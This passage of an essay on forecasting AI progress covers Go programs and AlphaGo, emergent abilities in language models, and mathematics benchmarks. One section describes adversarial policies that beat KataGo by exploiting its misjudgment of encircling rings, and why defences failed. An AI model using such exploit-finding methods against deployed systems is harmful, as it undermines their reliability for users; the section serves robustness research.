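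|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 plies | 3 million | 0.02 seconds | 7.8 billion | 39 seconds |
| 12 plies | 3.7 billion | 18 seconds | 490 trillion | 28 days |

The times assume ideal pruning and 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue's top speed. If computers double in speed every two years, a chess program can search one ply deeper about every five years and a Go program about every eight. Both programs still make progress, though slowly, so the number of moves cannot be the whole explanation.

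The greater difficulty was scoring the final positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. All Go stones are alike, and their value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture them, which may become clear only dozens of moves later. Nobody found a quick formula that judged this well. Faster computers let programs search further ahead, but the programs still could not evaluate the resulting positions accurately.

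Go programs of the 1990s were very weak. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur player, gave the program Many Faces of Go a head start of 29 stones and won. Forecasts reflected this. Shortly after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take another ten years, though he said he did not like making predictions. A computer did it less than two years later.

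Hut's estimate was defensible if he assumed that methods would stay the same. Coulom had helped invent the best method of the day and knew it better than almost anyone, yet he still overestimated the wait by about eight years. Forecasters can therefore be too pessimistic about a real barrier, because a new method can remove it well before the old trend would have.

### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo

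In 2006, Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. The program judges a position by playing the game out to the end many times with random or nearly random moves and counting how often each side wins. A finished Go game is easy to score, so the program doesn't need a formula for judging unfinished positions. Although the moves are poor, the side with the better position still tends to win more of these games.

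The program also uses the results to decide where to search next. It repeats four steps thousands of times: it follows the tree from the current position to the edge of what it has explored, adds a new position, plays a random game from there, and updates the win counts of every move along the path. In the version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in the same year, the program follows at each point the move with the highest value of

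*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times it has tried the move, *w* is the number of wins that followed, *N* is the number of times it has reached the position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much it explores. Suppose that *c* is 1, and that one move has won 60 games out of 100 while another has won 4 out of 10. The first scores 0.82 and the second 1.09, so the program tries the second again, because ten games are too few to reject it. As the counts grow, most of the effort goes to the moves that keep winning, and the tree becomes deep in a few places instead of equally shallow everywhere.

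Monte Carlo tree search gave programs a usable way to judge positions, and more computation improved their play again. By 2014 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, could beat a top professional when given a four-stone head start.

DeepMind made the next advance with AlphaGo, which combined this kind of search with two neural networks. The policy network gives each possible move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time. The team then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. It learned from millions of positions in AlphaGo's games against itself, each labelled with the game's winner.

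The policy network reduced the number of moves worth searching, and the value network judged positions more accurately than random games alone. In DeepMind's tests, the policy network won 85% of its games without any search against Pachi, a leading open-source program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. In its match against the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. AlphaGo later beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 the following year.

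Dreyfus's analysis fits Go better than chess. Counting out moves failed in Go because programs also needed a way to see at a glance where to look. The policy network provides much of this ability, but it runs on an ordinary digital computer. Dreyfus had identified a real weakness in the programs of his day but drew too strong a conclusion about the computers they ran on.

Computation was also necessary. Training such networks took graphics processors far faster than anything available in the 1990s, and AlphaGo used many of them to play. Once the method existed, more computation brought steady gains, consistent with "The Bitter Lesson". The developers of KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, estimate that each doubling of speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points, though they base their ratings on games between KataGo's own networks.

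Go programs are now far ahead of people. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had five hours for the final game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Observers had thought that even one win would be a success for him, so the gap may be smaller than many players believed.

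### A weakness in superhuman programs

Shin won with a head start and excellent play. Much weaker players can beat KataGo on equal terms if they know a particular trick. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the trick by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network but had no access to the network's parameters.

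The first adversary won on a technicality by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. To block this, the team changed when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary, which found a flaw in KataGo's play. The adversary sets up a group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and losing it decides the game.

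This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. Human experts can learn its strategy and use it themselves. Other leading Go programs have the same weakness.

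KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a cause in a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Go has been un-solved*. To know whether a group is in danger, a program must count its liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu thought that the network did this by passing information between neighbouring stones, a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails when the stones form a loop. Loops were so rare in KataGo's games against itself that training did little to improve this method. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

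*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Wu had introduced the first in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained such rings. KataGo then handled the original attack well, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wu added examples of that attack to the training too, and Tseng and colleagues found another that worked.

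For the second defence, the team ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training an attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but often lost to the ninth-round attacker. The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, so Wu's explanation suggested that another design might do better. The team trained a Go program with a transformer, the design behind most language models, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness.

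| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Games won by the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so extra search helped against some attacks. None of the three defences made KataGo as reliable as a person. An amateur who has seen the trick can recognise a ring of any size, while KataGo had to learn each variation separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself rarely meets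 strange strategies.

KataGo became superhuman at Go without learning to judge rings of stones reliably, which amateurs can do, and years of further training did not fix this. More computation might still help if developers use it differently. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computation, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defences. A faster way to find attacks might give KataGo enough varied examples to learn the general rule. In August 2026, KataGo's developers began using transformers in its main training run. They reported greater strength and efficiency but did not announce a fix for the ring weakness, and the failure of the earlier transformer program suggests that the new design alone will not fix it.

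## Arithmetic in language models and the dispute over sudden abilities

Developers trained KataGo to play Go, and both its strength and its blind spot came from that training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token of ordinary text and did not set out to teach it to add, yet the largest version could do sums that the smaller versions nearly always got wrong. Researchers first treated this as a leading example of an ability that appears suddenly with scale. It later became the main example in an argument that many such jumps come from how researchers score their tests.

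### Sums that only the larger models could do

In 2020, OpenAI published tests of GPT-3's arithmetic that used few-shot prompting, in which the model is given a few solved examples before the question but no further training. The version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right, and fewer than 10% of longer ones. The version with 175 billion parameters got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones.

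Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. By emergent they meant absent from smaller models, present in larger ones and not predictable from the smaller models' results. Their catalogue lists the scale at which each ability appeared, including these:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
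| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after special training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

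The scale at which an ability appears depends on the model as well as the task. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 scored above zero at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion, with about five times as much training compute. Wei and colleagues accepted that better data or methods could lower these thresholds.

The last row of the table shows how much a method can matter. Researchers trained small models to write out the intermediate steps of a sum. This began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth of GPT-3's size. The comparison is uneven, because those models were trained on addition and GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt. Still, the result shows that long addition does not require 175 billion parameters.

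In another case, more scale was enough where experts had suspected that a new design was needed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test of word meanings in the table. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be that GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and proposed trying a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and scored above chance with about eight times GPT-3's training compute. The catalogue also lists dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance.

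### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Wei and colleagues noted that the all-or-nothing scores in their own graphs could hide steady progress, because they give no credit for a nearly correct answer. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not improved.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this point into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is correct is then that probability raised to the fifth power. A model that gets 50% of digits right will get only about 3% of answers right, while one that gets 90% of digits right will get 59% of answers right, and one that gets 99% of digits right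 will get 95%.

Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to the scaling laws. If the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, it is (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is *e* raised to minus the loss. For an answer of *K* tokens, the expected score under each rule is roughly

whole answer correct: e^(−*K* × loss)

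number of wrong tokens: *K* × (1 − e^(−loss))

The table applies these formulas to answers of five one-digit tokens from a series of hypothetical models, each with half the loss of the one before.

| Loss per digit | Digits correct | Average wrong digits per answer | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
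| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% |

The number of wrong digits falls from the start, while the share of correct answers barely moves at first and then climbs quickly. Testing with few questions or few models can make the rise look even sharper. On a 100-question test, the first model would score exactly zero about 97% of the time, so its weak ability would look like no ability. A researcher who tested only the second and fifth models would see accuracy jump from 2% to 61%.

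Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI then made available to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the team scored whole answers as right or wrong, performance showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model got some answers completely right, more often than expected by chance.

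Most of the other published cases came from models that outsiders could not use, so the team looked for a pattern in the published results. Two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, and both are all-or-nothing. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives a point only if the model's most probable option is correct. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. BIG-Bench also has tens of thousands of combinations of task, scoring rule and model family, so a search through them could find some steep curves by chance.

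Finally, the team deliberately created jumps in image systems, where nobody had reported them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the team counted the share of images with errors below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. In two further experiments, networks learned to identify handwritten characters or digits. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly as the networks grew, but the scores jumped when the team gave credit only if a network identified every image in a group correctly.

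These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way. The paper explicitly allows that language models may have real emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

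The simple formula also doesn't fully explain GPT-3's addition scores. If the model's errors had been independent and equally likely in sums of every length, its 80% score on three-digit additions would imply about 93% accuracy per digit, and therefore about 69% on five-digit additions, but it scored about 10%. Longer sums must also have made each digit harder to get right, perhaps because they involve more carrying. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and use it only as an approximation.

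### Thresholds that better scoring does not remove

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A model that gets 90% of digits right will get about two in five of its five-digit sums wrong, which makes it useless for payroll. The effect is stronger in longer jobs. A system that must do 20 sums without a mistake will succeed 36% of the time if it is 95% reliable on each, and 98% if it is 99.9% reliable. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the measure that matters to users or policymakers may itself be all-or-nothing. On this view, a tool can become useful quite suddenly even though the underlying progress is smooth, and someone tracking its partial scores could see the change coming.

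Tasks on which partial scores are also flat provide a stronger reply. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted each model's results on 12 tests against its loss instead of its size. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose gradually. This threshold applies only to their data and their way of dividing text into tokens.

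Du and colleagues then scored the exam questions by the probability the models gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount, however small. This measure also improved only below the threshold. The Brier score gave a less clear result, because it was already improving above the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily mean the models were getting better at the task. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that puts all its confidence in one wrong option out of four scores 2, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore improve when a model that cannot do the task merely becomes less confident. This also weakens Schaeffer's LaMDA test, because a smoothly improving Brier score does not establish that the ability itself was growing smoothly.

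Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the unpredictability to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%. It answers wrongly if another option has 40%, but correctly if the others have 25%, 25% and 20%. To predict the score, a forecaster must know how probability moves among the wrong options as well as how much goes to the right one.

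Some abrupt changes are also visible inside models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the best-studied case, the induction head. An attention head is a component that picks out which earlier tokens to use for a prediction. An induction head continues repeated patterns, so that after "A B C A B" it favours C. The models that Olsson and colleagues examined in 2022 formed induction heads between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and in the same period they became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this improvement by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th, so the result did not depend on an all-or-nothing score. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based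 Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures during training.

However, these changes occur while a single model is being trained, and they do not prove that larger models will differ abruptly from smaller ones. The internal change may also be less sudden than the change in scores. Some small networks memorise their training examples in modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) and only much later begin to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. Researchers found that the general method had been developing gradually inside such networks while their scores on new sums stayed near chance. Barez and colleagues conclude that the way answers are scored explains some reported jumps but not all, and they leave open which of the others reflect a real change in how a model works.

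### The luck of a training run

Most graphs of ability against scale show one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models of each size, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size.

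At many model sizes, the results were bimodal. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer sums, others had not, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually. To see how this affects a graph, suppose that a failed run always scores 5% and a successful one 95%.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
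| Small | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Very large | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average rises steadily, but the most common result jumps from 5% to 95% between the medium and large models. A researcher who trains one model of each size will usually see such a jump, and where it falls depends partly on chance. In the real experiments, the scores within each cluster also changed with size, so a series of runs that all fell in the same cluster could produce a smooth curve. Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and sudden curves among models with the same data and settings.

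The two clusters remained when the team measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller model size than a typical graph would show. One-layer models never learned to handle longer sums, however wide the team made them. With three layers, some runs suddenly did very well, but most succeeded only with even larger models. The smallest model that can learn a task may therefore be much smaller than the first model that researchers see perform it.

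Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the team instead took two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced their final layers with random values and continued their training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all runs of the 500-million-parameter model scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a cluster near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored roughly 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently at 10%. The split was mostly between models that had learned to answer a multiple-choice question and models that had not, and learning to do that is a much smaller step than learning law or chemistry. It is also uncertain how far results from models with replaced final layers apply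 to large models trained from scratch.

### Separate skills behind a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why overall loss can be smooth even if models gain some skills in sudden steps. It supposes that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful first.

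The theory also assumes that usefulness follows a power law. The share of predictions that depend on the *k*th skill in the order is proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Once a model has learned the first *n* skills, its remaining reducible loss comes from the predictions that depend on later ones, whose combined share is proportional to *n*^−α. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large can hold twice as many skills, so the loss falls as a power law of model size. Each new skill reduces the loss so little that the curve looks smooth, even though performance on the predictions that need that skill changes abruptly.

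Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. Each input included a string of 100 zeros and ones and a label for one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular positions in the string contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. Larger networks, and those trained on more data, solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved over a narrow range of scale, while the average loss followed a power law.

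The results on real text are less clear. The team tracked the loss on individual tokens across different sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts when a token requires a single skill. On most, it fell at several sizes, which the team explains by supposing that predicting those tokens draws on many skills. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can then fit both sudden and gradual curves.

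Later work supports parts of the theory and challenges others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a related model in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. For forecasters, the theory's most useful suggestion is that an ability may arrive late because examples of it are rare in the training data, not because it is especially difficult. Developers could then produce it sooner by adding examples, without building a larger model.

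### Forecasting an ability before it arrives

Loss predicts average performance better than performance on any single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a predictable relation between loss and the average error over many tests, but left predicting individual tests to later work. Lourie and colleagues found a clean trend in only 39% of individual tasks. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change a task's trend.

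Snell and colleagues tried to predict abilities that existing models did not yet show. Their method uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. They began with copies of a three-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of its training. All of these performed at or close to chance when prompted with a few examples. After fine-tuning, the better copies rose above chance, and with more fine-tuning data, weaker copies did too. The team fitted the relation between the amount of data and the loss at which scores began to rise:

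*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

Here *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, α and *C* are fitted constants. Setting *D* to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of *E* for a model without fine-tuning.

The team checked these forecasts against models with seven and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared. They then left out the most advanced copies to see how early the method would have worked. For MMLU, the ability appeared at 4.3 times the compute needed to forecast it. The ratio was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, but only 2.3 and 1.9 for tests of grammar and common sense. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold each year, those ratios amount to between six months and a year of warning.

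Such forecasting is useful but limited. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but only where smaller models had already begun to succeed. Fine-tuning requires someone to name the ability and collect examples of it, so it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of. A forecast also holds only for a given body of training data. When Snell and colleagues compared two series of models that differed only in their data, one acquired abilities earlier. They also forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which solved almost none of a set of hard programming problems at 70 billion parameters, would begin to solve them at around 325 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data, which they noted was reportedly not well suited to programming.

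In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) addressed the narrower problem of predicting when a particular model will acquire an ability during training. Howe studied induction, the ability to continue repeated patterns. Induction heads rely on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which passes on information about the preceding token. Howe tested whether the formation of this component predicts when induction will emerge.

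The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds, trained on an artificial language. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the training up to that point, and the models formed it in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction. A warning based on training loss matched the order equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none of them set off a false alarm.

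Howe then settled the forecasting rule before testing it on new models. The rule gave a 300-step range for each model, and the ability arrived within that range in all 10 models of a wider design and in nine of 10 trained on a different artificial language. The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which previous-token heads were useful for another purpose, because all 10 models that could not learn induction triggered false alarms. Combining the internal signal with early signs in the models' behaviour removed these false alarms. Changing the learning rate or batch size also altered the number of steps between the signal and the ability. A better rule was that the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appears, and this held for all five models in a further test.

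These are careful results on one ability in very small models. The method depends on knowing which internal component comes before the ability, and nobody knows this for most abilities of concern. A developer of a leading model trains it once and has no set of deliberately blocked models for measuring false alarms. Howe states these limits and does not claim that the method is ready for the largest systems. The method also needs a training run in progress, so it cannot show whether a model ten times larger would gain a new ability.

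### What "sudden" can still mean

In addition, the steepest rise was in the share of completely correct answers. That mattered to anyone who needed correct sums, but a forecaster who counted wrong digits could have seen the improvement earlier. Progress was sudden in a stronger sense on the exam questions that Du and colleagues used, because even the probability of the correct answer did not improve until the loss fell below a threshold. After that point, however, scores climbed gradually.

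These curves do not show how quickly models gain an ability over time. OpenAI trained the different sizes of GPT-3 as one family, so the differences between them do not reflect progress from year to year. A method that needs less compute can also make an ability appear sooner, as researchers showed by teaching small models to write out their working. Language models have since gone from failing at four-digit sums to proving open conjectures in mathematics, with the help of methods that the 2022 graphs did not include.

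Scores of zero across model sizes are weak evidence that current methods cannot produce an ability. The scoring may hide partial success, the one model trained at each size may have done badly by chance, or the training data may contain too few examples. Researchers can check these possibilities by giving partial credit, repeating small training runs and fine-tuning, respectively. If models still make no progress on a task after these checks, the case for a real barrier is much stronger, though the next increase in scale can still overturn it, as PaLM's success with word meanings showed.

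## Mathematics, from competition problems to open conjectures

Competition mathematics looked like a barrier in 2021. Larger models were getting better at most language tasks, but their scores on school contest problems rose so slowly that no practical increase in size seemed likely to help. Five years later, AI systems settled three of the best-known open problems in mathematics in less than three months. The sceptics of 2021 published the calculation behind their view, and professional forecasters then predicted when progress would come, so we can check what they got right.

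### The 2021 extrapolation

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) and set aside 5,000 of them for testing. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose (the answer is seven). Every problem has a single final answer, so a program can do the marking. They also gave 20 problems each to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, losing marks only through arithmetic slips.

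The best language model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, got 6.9%. The team had trained it on 23 gigabytes of extra mathematics exercises. A version with 0.1 billion parameters and the same extra training got 5.4%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without the extra training, got 5.2%.

The team then assumed that the score would rise by the same number of points each time the model became ten times larger. The smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce the result:

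gain per tenfold increase = (6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.28 points

tenfold increases needed to reach 40% = (40 − 6.9) / 1.28 ≈ 26

parameters needed = 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that "scaling is not currently solving MATH" and that large gains would probably need new algorithms.

The figure was much less certain than the conclusion. It comes from extrapolating a 1.5-point rise over a 15-fold range of model sizes across another 26 orders of magnitude. If the largest model had scored one point higher, the same method would have given about 10²⁴ parameters, which is a hundred billion times fewer but still impractical. MATH also gives no credit for a solution containing a single error, which can hide early progress.

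Two of the team's other findings turned out to matter more. The extra exercises helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters, so the right data could substitute for a much larger model. Having the best model write out a solution before answering lowered its score from 6.9% to 5.3%. The team suspected that an early mistake made the rest of the solution go wrong.

### The forecasts and Minerva

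In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a member of the MATH team, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best MATH score any system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. Their combined forecasts were about 13% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt wrote that the last figure surprised him, since the best score at the time was 7%.

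At the end of June 2022, Google researchers announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark. They had continued training PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas that the usual cleaning of web text strips out. They then showed the model four worked examples and asked it to write out its solution to each problem. They had it solve each problem many times (64 for the largest version) and took the most common answer.

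| Model | Parameters | One written solution | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 1.5% | – |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% | – |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva | 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM rows support the sceptics. The 2021 trend, extended to 540 billion parameters, gives a score of about 10%, and PaLM got 8.8%. The comparison is rough, because PaLM had not trained on the team's exercises but did write out its working. Still, PaLM, a general model 360 times larger than the best one of 2021, scored about two points higher.

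Training on mathematical text made the largest difference, raising the biggest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%. It increased the benefit of size as well, with Minerva gaining nearly 11 points for each tenfold increase in parameters between 8 billion and 540 billion, about eight times as many as the 2021 models. The extrapolation was based on a fixed gain from scale, but the gain depended heavily on the training data.

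Every model in the table wrote out its solutions, so the table does not show how much written reasoning helped. Other experiments from 2022 measured this. On a set of easier word problems, PaLM's score rose from 18% to 57% when the examples in its prompt included the reasoning steps, while much smaller models gained little or got worse. So the technique that had failed in 2021 began to help once models were large enough to write several correct steps in a row.

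Voting added another 17 points. It works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers rarely match. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer on 30% of its attempts and its most common wrong answer on 15%. In 64 attempts, the correct answer will get about 19 votes and the wrong one about 10, so the correct one will win more than nine times in ten, even though any single attempt will probably fail. If the most common wrong answer instead came up 35% of the time, more attempts would make it more likely to win the vote.

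### Rewards for correct answers

Minerva learned only by predicting text. The next large gains came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, announced in September 2024, but published few details. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own method in January 2025.

The developer starts with problems whose answers are known. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, say 16, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The method then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

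*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i* and *A*ᵢ is called its advantage. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each of those gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training adjusts the parameters so that every token in the correct attempts becomes more probable and every token in the others less so, with a limit on how far one step can change the probabilities. If all 16 attempts fail, the problem contributes nothing.

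This training method does not grade the steps between the problem and the final answer. Habits such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often. DeepSeek applied the method directly to a model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it on worked examples. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest well above the level of most MATH problems, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

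Model size still mattered. DeepSeek reported that similar training brought a 32-billion-parameter model to only 47%. The same model reached 73% after training on solutions from DeepSeek's larger model.

Researchers disagree about how much of the ability is new. A team at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that the original models, if allowed hundreds of attempts at a problem, solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with rewards. This suggests that the ability was already present in a weak form and that the training mostly makes rare successes reliable. The finding supports the believers' view that prediction at scale produces the underlying ability. The extra training still matters, because a person with 256 different answers and no answer key cannot tell which one is right.

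### More computation per problem

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it produces, roughly two operations per parameter, whether the question is easy or hard. A model that has to answer immediately must therefore fit all its work into a few tokens. One that first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can do thousands of times as much work, and each step can use the results of earlier ones. The 2021 models gained nothing from this because their steps were too unreliable, but reinforcement learning made long chains of steps useful.

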